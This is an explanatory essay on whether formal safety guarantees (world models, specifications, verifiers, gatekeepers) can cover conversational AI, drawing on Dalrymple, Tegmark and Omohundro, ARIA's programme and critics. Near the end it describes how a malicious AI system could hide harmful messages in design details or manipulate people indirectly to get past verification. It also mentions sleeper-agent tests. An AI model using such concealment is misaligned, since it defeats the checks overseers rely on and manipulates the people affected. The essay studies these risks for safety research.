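# Whether most general-purpose AI use lies permanently outside formal safety guarantees

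## What a formal safety guarantee requires

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a stated safety condition or breaks it with at most a stated probability. Others can check the argument without trusting whoever produced it. Engineers already write such arguments for aircraft controllers, medical-device software and robots that must avoid collisions. Since 2023, a group of AI researchers has proposed that powerful AI should act only under guarantees of this kind.

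Most people, however, know AI as a general-purpose assistant that answers or acts on open-ended requests in ordinary language. They use it for conversation, advice, writing and research, and nobody has formally defined safe behaviour for those activities. Whether formal guarantees could ever cover them depends on what a guarantee requires.

One reason to want a formal guarantee is that testers can try only a finite number of inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A proof would cover every case that its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test.

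### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and his co-authors gave the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) to a family of proposals that share three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system, or a single output, meets the specification relative to the world model. Some designs add a gatekeeper, which lets an output through only if the verifier has passed it.

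An AI system follows a policy π, a rule that picks an action from everything observed so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification φ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes φ(π, m), or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result falls within limits people set in advance. Because the result depends on m as well as π, the same AI system may fail under a different model.

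Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a scale for each. A few rungs show the spread.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the condition holds in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system (2) | Hand-written formulas for a few limited properties (3) | A complete encoding of everything people might want (7) |
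| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc tests (1) | An automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

On the verifier's scale, strong guarantees start at level 8. A full proof shows that the probability of a violation is zero relative to the model. A sound upper bound is weaker but often good enough, since it guarantees that the true probability is no higher than the stated one. Estimates below that level approach the right answer as computing time grows, but with no guarantee of how close they are when the computation stops. A single system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

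Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, and the proposals rely on this. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls for AI systems to deliver certificates with their answers. A certificate is extra information that lets a very simple program confirm that an answer is correct. A powerful, untrusted AI system can then do the searching, because a small trusted checker will reject its mistakes. This makes only the verifier's job easier. The programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), observes that trust then concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine carefully.

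### Inputs and outputs, or outcomes in the world

"This program never prints this string" is a specification over inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check it from the program alone. The program is not enough to check "Nobody is injured", which is a specification over outcomes, because injuries happen outside the computer.

DNA synthesis, one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues consider, shows the difference between proving an input-output rule and guaranteeing an outcome. Engineers could plausibly prove that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. Guaranteeing that nothing the machine makes will cause disease requires a model of how molecular structure relates to illness. The list is only a proxy for that outcome, because it protects people only from sequences its compilers knew were dangerous.

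Dalrymple writes that input-output specifications, the simpler kind, can define properties such as adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs altered to cause errors) "but not any physical kind of safety". For physical safety, someone has to describe the system's surroundings in enough detail to define the harm in question.

### Why a guarantee is only as good as its model

No model of the surroundings is exact, but a proof only requires a sound overapproximation, which is a model that may include outcomes that can't happen but never leaves out one that can. For example, nobody can predict where a pedestrian near a self-driving car will step, but a model can allow a step in any direction at any speed up to some limit. If the car avoids a collision in all of those cases, it avoids one in the case that occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, as a set of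 possibilities without probabilities, so that nobody has to build an accurate model of a mind.

A wider set of possibilities makes the system more cautious because fewer actions pass the check. A car that had to allow for every possibility would stay parked. If the set is too narrow, for example because a cyclist rides faster than the maximum speed in the model, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the car may hit the cyclist.

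Small errors also add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be good enough. The first is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a model at least puts them in writing. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must itself be operating in a fairly predictable world. The first reply seems right, but it doesn't make the model any easier to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists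 world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct. The second reply applies to long plans aimed at a definite result, and has much less force for a remark that influences a person's decision.

### A guarantee for an electricity grid

Electricity grids were among the first candidate applications of the ARIA programme. The British grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz), which falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose that an AI controller decides when batteries and power stations inject extra power. A simple state for this problem has four numbers:

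x = (f, E, ΔP, R)

Here f is the frequency, E the energy stored in rotating machines (the system's inertia), ΔP the gap between supply and demand, and R the reserve power on hand. A standard equation, in simplified form, links them:

df/dt = 50 × ΔP / (2E)

This equation reproduces a calculation in *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, which proposed a new minimum for inertia on the British system, operated by NESO. If a unit supplying 1.8 gigawatts fails and leaves E at 90 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), frequency falls at 0.5 Hz per second, the fastest rate NESO wants to allow. The failure removes about 12 GVA·s of inertia, so the system needs 102 GVA·s beforehand.

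The forbidden region comes from existing engineering practice. According to Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent study for the energy regulator, automatic equipment starts to cut off customers at 48.8 Hz to save the rest of the system. At 0.5 Hz per second, with no response from the controller, frequency would get there from 50 Hz in 2.4 seconds. The region and the bound are then:

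U = {x : f ≤ 48.8}

P(x enters U at any time during the year) ≤ δ

The remaining steps are to choose δ and prove the inequality. One method uses a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns each state a nonnegative number. B must be at least 1 everywhere in U and at most δ in the starting state, and its expected value must never rise from one moment to the next under any disturbance the model allows. These conditions imply that the system enters U with probability at most δ. A checker has to confirm only these conditions, regardless of how the AI system found B.

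Nobody has done this for the British grid. It would be hard, though every line of the attempt has a definite meaning. NESO expects frequency to fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years under its policy, or a δ of roughly 3% a year, but that figure is an estimate from simulations and event statistics. Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be tractable, and places more hope in certificates that AI systems learn to produce.

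The model can also be checked against real events. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) compares the simulated frequency for a disturbance on 14 March 2025 with the recorded frequency and finds close agreement. A consultancy rebuilt the simulation with different software and got the same curves. Ofgem asked for further evidence before it approved the policy in May 2026, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* page.

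Even so, the result depends on the model's inputs. NESO's estimate for a milder drop, to 49.2 Hz, went from once in 29 years to once in 23 between two annual reports, mainly because its analysts gave simultaneous failures a higher probability. Bell notes that no operator can guarantee supply against all possible disturbances, so British rules list the events that the operator must be able to withstand. A proof would have to use that list as an assumption.

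The specification can also have gaps. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives "never let voltage drop below X level" as an example of a rule that engineers could express mathematically. Dalrymple was writing shortly after the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, which ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, later called the first of its kind. Voltage had risen too high, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) describes it as the first blackout caused by overvoltage. A controller proven to follow only the low-voltage rule could still have allowed that rise. Dalrymple's rule was an illustration, and engineers would normally set both upper and lower limits. But NESO's frequency model treats the whole country as a single point, so it cannot represent a rise in voltage at one substation.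 Dalrymple proposes monitoring the real grid for signs that it has left the conditions the model describes.

### A guarantee for "Should I leave my job?"

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Should I leave my job?", and a gatekeeper may release the reply only with a guarantee that it will not harm the user. The user might act on the reply. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people who talked with AI for 20 minutes later reported having followed its advice on health, careers and relationships.

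The state would have to include the user's savings, health, family, skills, prospects, beliefs and wants. The assistant knows a few of these from the conversation, but a specification could still list them all as variables, with wide ranges for the unknown ones.

The next requirement, a rule for how a reply changes the state, is harder to meet. One option is to overapproximate by assuming that the user might do anything after reading the reply. This is sound but useless, because a user who might do anything might come to harm after any reply, including a refusal to answer, so the gatekeeper would block every reply. The alternative is a statistical model of how people respond to advice, which could make useful predictions but could not be guaranteed to cover every possible response. A weaker guarantee might still be possible if its bound included the model's error.

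The attempt stops at defining the forbidden region U, without which there is no event whose probability a verifier could bound. For the grid, U was a single inequality. For the user, somebody has to write down which futures count as harm from the advice, and even a perfect forecast of those futures would not settle that. The user may resign, earn less and be happier, or stay, earn more and regret it for years. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice, since people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

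A randomised trial of career reflection measured its outcomes but had no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Participants worked through a four-day programme either in conversation with an AI agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a static form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the larger of its two studies, the agent's users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful, but also more flexible about their careers. The trial left open whether the added flexibility was good or bad for them.

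A substitute is easy to write, for example "the user's income does not fall by more than a fifth within a year". This restores U and, with a good enough model, perhaps a bound. But it would block sound advice to leave a job that is ruining someone's health, and allow advice to stay. Users could instead set their own limit, such as never having less than six months' rent in the bank. That would provide a specification, but predicting what a reply will lead to would still be difficult, and the guarantee would cover only the savings limit.

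Rules about inputs and outputs remain available throughout general-purpose use. Nepal and colleagues reviewed all 17,930 turns of the trial's conversations and found that the agent had kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a cap on the length of replies. It was also instructed not to flatter, but it praised participants in half of its turns. A program can enforce the length cap on every reply but has no comparable test for flattery. Neither rule determines whether anyone should resign.

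### Coverage and permanence

The two examples also show why the question "how much of AI could guarantees cover?" needs to specify the kind of coverage. Coverage of use is the share of what people do with AI that guarantees reach, counted for instance in conversations or tasks. Coverage of value is the share of AI's economic benefit, and coverage of risk is the share of the harm that AI might cause. A verified grid controller would add nothing to a count of conversations, but NESO estimates that its lower inertia requirement alone saves £96 million a year, and a controller that failed could black out a country. Career advice may fill a great many conversations, but each reply puts little at stake beyond one person's life. Low coverage of one kind is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

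"Permanently" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a formal guarantee is impossible in principle, whatever advances come in AI or mathematics. Supporting that claim would require a theorem, such as the undecidability results that critics cite, or an argument that words like "harm" have no precise meaning to formalize. The word can also mean that a guarantee will arrive, if at all, only after society has come to depend on the systems in question. That is a forecast about the pace of research, and faster progress could overturn it.

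In the career example, building a better model of how people respond to advice is a research problem, however hard. More computing power will not settle disagreement about what counts as a good life, but people can agree on narrower limits and write those down. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. The lack of a formal definition of safe advice today is therefore weak evidence that none is possible.

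## 2023 to mid-2024: the first proposals and the share of AI's value they aimed to cover

The researchers who opened this debate did not exclude conversation or advice from their proposals. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually every task. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI. Omohundro is an AI researcher. Both later co-authored the GS AI paper with Dalrymple.

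### Why Tegmark and Omohundro saw only one path

Under their plan, people only ever deploy AGI as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. AI systems may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify, so they would generally not deploy neural networks. Neural networks would instead discover knowledge and algorithms, which other AI tools would rewrite as conventional code. Today's kind of chatbot would therefore never receive a guarantee, and verified software with the same abilities would have to replace it.

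Their argument that no other path exists starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. People could in principle rely on systems that happen to be safe without a proof, but would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

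This reasoning applies only to properties that somebody has already stated formally, and it gives no reason to expect that "harmful advice" can be stated that way. It also ignores that a proof may be too long for anyone to find, and that a violation may be too hard to find as well. For example, anyone could in principle read an encrypted message by guessing the key, but people trust encryption because nobody can try enough keys.

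Tegmark and Omohundro mention one requirement that concerns conversation. They write that an owner who wants to be sure an AGI "never lies" must impose that rule and refuse to run any version that does not provably obey it, but they do not formally define a lie.

They recommend starting with much narrower problems that are unsolved but easy to specify, such as building a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, before anyone tries to formalize "don't drive humanity extinct". They would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories against attacks by AI, then the chips that run AGI and the factories that make those chips.

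One of their scenarios shows how this would reduce risk without a definition of good conversation. Terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, release it from drones and spread their message with social media bots. In a provably safe infrastructure, none of the design system, the chips, the DNA synthesiser or the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The bots would need a proof of humanness before they could influence the media. This check depends on whether the speaker is human, so nobody has to define harmful persuasion. It would not protect a user who knowingly asks an AI system for advice.

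Tegmark and Omohundro did not estimate what such infrastructure would cost or what share of AI's benefits it would preserve. They asked instead whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world economy is about $105 trillion a year.

### Tegmark's proposal to outlaw AGI without safety bounds

In a talk about the paper, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal. He compared this with the law on medicines, which bars a company from selling a drug without figures on how many people will suffer side effects. The 2023 paper makes the same comparison, with one difference in enforcement. Makers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that it cannot run any code without a proof of compliance, so a developer could not ignore the law.

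The comparison with medicines supports a weaker standard than proof. Drug companies estimate side effects statistically, by testing samples of patients. A law modelled on drug approval could accept similar evidence for AI, but that evidence would not be a formal safety guarantee. Tegmark's words "at least" are compatible with this.

In the same talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration that the approach was possible. He and a colleague, Ziming Liu, trained a neural network to add binary numbers, then used an automated procedure to extract a Python program from it. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. Because addition has an exact specification that everyone accepts, the demonstration addressed how to turn a network into verifiable code, but not how to specify open-ended tasks.

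In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) advised American legislators to ban uncontrollable AI, a ban that would not have covered most existing AI use. He divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable systems that far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks. He asked for independent audits and licences for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrow systems in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. Developers would have to prove that a system was suitable, but the audits he described consist of risk assessments and continued monitoring. He would deny licences to uncontrollable AI, at least until people were certain they had adequate protocols for it.

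A general-purpose assistant of about human ability would belong to the middle group, for which Tegmark did not ask for a mathematical proof. He also told the senators that the current generation of AI could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had conceived. If so, society would lose little by waiting for proofs before building anything stronger. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), by November 2024 Tegmark was arguing against building AGI at all, calling it "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He recommended "tool AI" for practical problems instead.

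### A general framework with mostly specific examples

The GS AI paper of May 2024 also began with a universal aim. Dalrymple and colleagues defined the AI safety problem as ensuring that AI systems reliably avoid harmful behaviour, even when they are more intelligent than people, and proposed strategies for "solving this problem in general". But they placed the burden of providing guarantees on developers only above certain thresholds of risk or capability.

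To describe such thresholds, they borrow Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 they placed many language models at this level. Level 3 covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. They expect strong guarantees to become increasingly critical from Level 3 on.

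A threshold of this kind sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are, but the share of use it covers depends on what people do with those systems. A general-purpose assistant may answer questions about both careers and pathogens. Once it crosses the threshold, a rule that applies to the whole system also applies to its harmless conversations, so the developer would have to guarantee those too or serve them with a weaker system.

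Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are harder to write for assistants. Designers of a task-specific service can often define safety by its context, they write, whereas a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm. They consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which would remove the need to predict what happens to the user. But a verifier would need to read the system's beliefs reliably, which is difficult for opaque models.

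Their eight worked examples are mostly specific applications:

- translating code from one programming language to another
- self-driving cars
- household robots
- medical diagnosis
- managing data centres
- rewriting old software so that it is provably free of bugs
- screening orders for DNA and similar molecules
- stabilising the climate

None of the proposed applications is a general chatbot. Medical diagnosis comes closest, since the system would give treatment advice and its proposed world model covers the human body and the patient's environment. The goal in its specification, precise diagnoses and effective treatments, is stated in ordinary language and still has to be formalized. The central requirement for code translation, that the new program behave like the old one, already has a mathematical meaning.

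Dalrymple and colleagues write that verified sensors, remote kill switches and hardware that works only in permitted locations may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not. This claim is about how much risk guarantees could cover, since a verified kill switch could limit the damage from a dangerous system without certifying any of its answers. They also recommend pursuing guarantees alongside cheaper methods such as testing.

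### What the UK programme chose to work on

The largest early test of these ideas was ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million for it over four years, with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme aimed to produce a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

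In his thesis for the programme, Dalrymple calls the gatekeeper approach a "viable, universal solution" for "many economically and socially valuable applications". "Universal" suggests a wider scope than "many", and the programme's structure helps to explain the mismatch. Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each aimed at a common objection. The first would show that people can formally specify safety in the real world, the second would train a controller that has guarantees and still outperforms ordinary ones, and the third would get an organisation to use such a system. Success in a single domain would be enough to refute the claim that guarantees are never possible, but it would not show that they are possible in every domain.

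Dalrymple listed seven criteria for choosing the early applications, two of which bear directly on general-purpose use. A problem should be "known in principle", meaning that the main difficulty is not a lack of scientific understanding or trouble observing what happens. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in starting conditions do not make forecasts unreliable. He preferred problems that are hard because they have many interacting parts. Electricity grids fit this description well, unlike career advice.

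The other criteria concern usefulness and testing. Engineers should be able to try small versions of a problem before large ones and compare the new system with an existing method. Benefits should reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The data should be free of systemic bias, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it. Finally, concerns about reliability should currently be keeping AI out of the field. This criterion weighs against choosing casual conversation, where people had already adopted AI without guarantees.

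These criteria were for an early demonstration within a programme of a few years, so they are weak evidence of the method's eventual limits. Dalrymple's list of candidates also includes some that fit the criteria only loosely, such as weather prediction, which is notoriously sensitive to starting conditions, and long-term research planning, which depends on discoveries nobody has made. It also includes complex business processes, which overlap with what office workers ask assistants to do.

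Dalrymple expected gatekeepers to open up commercial activities in which reliability is key, "unlike entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". A later version of the thesis replaces "unlike" with "beyond". In both versions, he was describing where customers would pay for reliability. He was not claiming that AI in those four industries is harmless, and his wider plan would not have exempted them.

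The thesis does contain a specification general enough to cover any activity. In words, it limits this probability:

P(someone suffers harm if the AI acts, but would not if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The comparison with doing nothing avoids blaming the AI system for harm that would have happened anyway. But the formula works only after somebody has defined "harm", which is the step where the career example stopped. The original thesis uses "Harmed" as its example of a term to define, while Dalrymple's later text uses "Injured", a condition that a doctor can usually confirm. The later text also describes the systems to be trained as special-purpose, with domain-specific guarantees that last for a limited period.

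Dalrymple acknowledged that any such result depends on assumptions. In TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), he compared the programme to an American military project that had used formal verification to protect a small drone from hackers. He said engineers on that project could rule out vulnerabilities only by assuming limits on what an attacker could do to the physical device.

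### Five per cent of AI's value, for less than 15 years

Dalrymple's most ambitious plan was for the leading AI developers to agree to use frontier systems only inside arrangements that provide quantitative guarantees, until one of these guaranteed systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. They could then safely release the full potential of superhuman AI. He wrote that for the agreement to hold, the restricted period should last less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI would produce.

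A chart in the thesis gives three estimates of these quantities. It estimates the perception at the time as 30 years and 3% of the value. After a successful programme, the perception would be 13 years and 6%, while the reality would be 10 years and 20%. The appendix gives 16.9% instead of 20%, and another chart's caption gives 16.6%. Dalrymple does not explain the difference, but it hardly affects the result.

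The reasoning comes from a game with two players, which could be countries or companies. Each chooses between safe design, meaning AI only inside guaranteed systems, and mainstream development. Winning the race with mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. Safe design is worth a fraction α of the mainstream value, because its users give up most of AI's benefits for a while:

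α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here T is the length of the restricted period in years, and α₀ is the share of value available during it. The factor γ makes each year count for slightly less than the year before. Dalrymple set it at 1/1.0533, using the US Federal Reserve's interest rate of 5.33%. γᵀ is the weight of all the years after the restriction ends, when the full value becomes available.

For T = 10, γᵀ is about 0.595, so the first ten years carry 40.5% of the total weight and later years 59.5%. With α₀ at 16.9%, α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%, nearly all of which comes from the period after the restriction.

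To get from α to the players' choices, Dalrymple assumes that mainstream development leads to an accident 50% of the time and safe design 0.6% of the time. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. Losing to a mainstream rival whose AI behaves well leaves a player with 10% of the winner's value, whereas losing to a safe one costs almost nothing, because the winner would share the benefits. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The expected payoffs to one player are then:

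| This player's choice | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 is the expected payoff for breaking the agreement while the other player keeps it. The player who breaks it wins the race 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. The remaining 0.03 comes from the cases in which the safe player wins anyway. Since both players get 0.66 if they keep the agreement, neither gains by breaking it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

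A race between two mainstream developers is also an equilibrium, because if one player switched to safe design alone, its payoff would drop from 0.28 to 0.08. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part. With these payoffs, a player should choose safe design only if the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. A successful research programme could make cooperation rational, but the players would still need some way to trust or check each other.

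Under the same assumptions, cooperation is stable if α is at least about 50.5%. Between roughly 28% and 50.5%, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. Below 28%, both would rather race.

| Case | Restricted period (T) | Share of value meanwhile (α₀) | α | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% | Both prefer to race |
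| Dalrymple's stated limits | 15 years | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma, narrowly |
| Perception after success | 13 years | 6% | 54% | Cooperation is stable |
| Reality after success | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% | Cooperation is stable |

Cooperation is not quite stable at Dalrymple's limits of exactly 15 years and 5%, but the discrepancy is small because he asked for less than 15 years and more than 5%. With a 5% share, cooperation is stable for periods up to about 14 years, and a full 15 years would need a share of about 8.6%.

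Cooperation remains stable in the model even if AI provides no economic value during the restricted period (α₀ = 0), provided that period lasts no more than about 13 years. The players accept the loss because they expect the full value later and because the alternative carries a 50% chance of disaster. In this model, shortening the wait helps sustain cooperation far more than adding a few percentage points of value.

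Dalrymple's plan therefore required guarantees to cover only a small share of AI's value for a limited time, along with a guaranteed system good enough to end the danger. Because the plan did not need guarantees for most AI use, proof that conversation lies permanently beyond them would not have defeated it. People would have gone without the strongest AI for conversation during that limited time, and used it without a formal guarantee afterwards.

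How much people would have given up depends on which systems the agreement restricts. Dalrymple refers to "frontier" AI in one place and "superhuman" AI in another. People could have kept the assistants they had in 2024 if the agreement covered only superhuman systems, but if it covered every frontier model, the leading chatbots would have needed guarantees or would have had to shut down.

### Which numbers Dalrymple chose

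Dalrymple took only one input, the interest rate, from data. He chose the others to illustrate the argument, including the 5% chance that a safe player wins against a mainstream one and the 10% of value left to the loser. He does not break down the shares of 3%, 6% and 20% by industry or task, so they don't show which uses of AI he expected guarantees to reach.

The assumed 50% chance of an accident matters most. Dalrymple justifies it as the "minimally confident" assumption, midway between certain success and certain disaster. This is a way to choose a number without evidence, and other people would choose differently. If the chance were 20%, safe design would have to retain about 81% of the mainstream value. Even with the 16.9% share, the restricted period could then last only about five years. Dalrymple's own sensitivity chart also shows that cooperation becomes easier as the assumed danger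 grows.

The result also depends on the discount rate. At 10% a year, a plausible rate for an impatient investor, α falls to 49% in Dalrymple's success case and the agreement no longer holds. At 1%, the rate in his sensitivity chart, α is 87% even in the case of 15 years and 5%. Whether a small share of value is enough therefore depends largely on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is and how patient they are.

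In an early LessWrong discussion of the thesis, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, one commenter called the 5% target a "95% safety tax" and questioned whether it would attract enough developers without worldwide enforcement. Players in the model cooperate because they fear an accident and hope for later gains, which partly answers this objection. But the model has only two players, and a third developer outside the agreement could still start the race.

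In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple estimated that the tasks AI could eventually perform with provable safety make up 5–12% of GDP, though by then he had given up on the global coordination that his game assumed. This range isn't directly comparable to the 5% target in the thesis, which was a share of the value that unconstrained AI would produce, a total that nobody has measured.

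## Mid-2024 to early 2025: critics ask about conversation, and proponents exclude it

Dalrymple and colleagues' May 2024 paper acknowledged that a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm, but left open whether anyone could write one. Critics raised the question soon after the paper appeared. By early 2025, one of its authors had written publicly that the approach did not suit chatbots.

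### A specification for changing someone's mind

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's lead authors, announced it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. A critic in the comments suggested testing the idea on mental influences, and asked what kind of specification would let an AI system radically change someone's ideas without driving them insane. The critic expected that finding an adequate one would be about as hard as finding a specification for ambitious value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values as a whole rather than making it obey particular limits. If so, GS AI would face the problem its proponents hoped to avoid.

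Dalrymple had suggested writing specifications in terms of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. The critic thought that somebody could probably formalize boundaries, but that they would not help here. A rule against breaking anyone's skin would still let a robot do most useful jobs. But good advice and manipulation both work by changing what a person thinks, so a rule that kept AI out of people's minds would forbid both.

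The critic also doubted that caution could make up for a poor specification. If nobody knows which specification is right and the AI system must satisfy many candidates at once, there may be no useful action that satisfies them all, so the system does nothing. Or it may steer the world onto whichever path is least harmful under the candidate specifications. People might not want that path, because the specifications describe what is safe but not what is good.

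Dalrymple appears to have written the main reply, since its author proposes parts of the framework in the first person and mentions an experiment he would like to fund. He agreed that if the approach failed, the most likely result would be a system that does nothing. He also accepted much of the point about minds. He wrote that until somebody solves ambitious value alignment, systems at level 4 or above on Anthropic's scale should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on in advance. Level 4 is one step above the systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Ambitious value alignment therefore seemed to him "a necessary prerequisite" for the safety of general-purpose chatbots at that level.

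Under this rule, people could ask such a system to design a bridge, and the bridge might change how they feel about their town, but the system could not argue with them about what kind of town to want.

He added that "world-changing GDP growth" does not require giving people direct access to such chatbots. Society could instead get the benefits from narrow uses, with agreed specifications and limits for each. His example was a fleet of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly damaging existing structures. Even these robots would talk to people only from a highly structured script. He acknowledged that such a task might not be enough to end the period of acute danger from AI.

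The reply concedes that guarantees won't cover most AI use, but still makes a claim about how much of AI's value they can cover. That fits the ARIA thesis, which needed guarantees to reach only a small share of that value. The reply also says that people should not have powerful chatbots yet, which is a stricter position than exempting them from guarantees as harmless.

The concession also depends on a capability threshold. It does not apply to the assistants people used in 2024, which were well below level 4. But if developers keep putting stronger models in the same chat products, more ordinary conversations will be with systems above the threshold, even if people keep asking the same things.

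### Hidden messages and unforeseen help

A powerful system can still influence people when it is kept away from conversation, and the reply described one way around that rule. A malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, then prove that the design meets its safety specification. As a remedy, the reply suggested a training method called a GFlowNet, which teaches a system to sample many different solutions in proportion to how good they are. This training would penalise needlessly complicated designs and any tendency to favour some designs over equally simple ones. The writer hoped to fund a test by the end of 2025, modelled on "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers train hidden bad behaviour into a model and see whether a safeguard removes it.

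The critic was not reassured, objecting that if the rule only stops direct influence, a malicious superintelligence can still manipulate people indirectly. It could do so through hidden messages, or by leaving something out, which makes a design no more complicated. The critic granted that indirect manipulation without added complexity is probably very hard, but said that level 4 systems can presumably do many very hard things. The critic seems right that this remedy does not merit the name "guaranteed safe". A training penalty makes bad behaviour less likely, but nobody has proved by how much, so it is not a formal guarantee in the GS AI paper's sense.

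The critic also replied, more generally, that people want AI to help in ways they had not thought of and to be unable to do harm. The critic doubted that they can have both, since allowing unforeseen helpful output seems to allow unforeseen harmful output too.

This is too strong as a general rule. One of the worked examples in the GS AI paper is code translation, where an AI system might write a faster program that no engineer would have imagined, and a verifier could still prove that it behaves exactly like the old one. The surprise is harmless because the specification covers nearly everything that matters about the result. The rule is much more plausible for conversation, because people often ask for advice to hear something they had not considered, and nobody has a specification that covers every way an unexpected remark could hurt.

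The two also disagreed about how much a safety threshold would achieve. The reply proposed limits such as one catastrophic event per millennium, with a penalty for AI systems that determine more about the future than the limit requires. The critic answered that most ways of staying under such a limit might still be highly undesirable. People want many things that no safety specification includes, and some of them may happen only if somebody deliberately makes them likely.

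### Dickson: whose mind would the model include?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of his examples was a chatbot that spreads misinformation, which looked to him even harder to model than harmful DNA. Whoever builds the world model cannot know where a reply will end up. The user might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the model should include.

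The specification is a separate difficulty. A rule that every statement must be true would not prevent misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. An overapproximation could account for the unknown readers by allowing for anyone, but some possible reader will misunderstand almost anything, so the gatekeeper would block every reply, as it did with the career advice.

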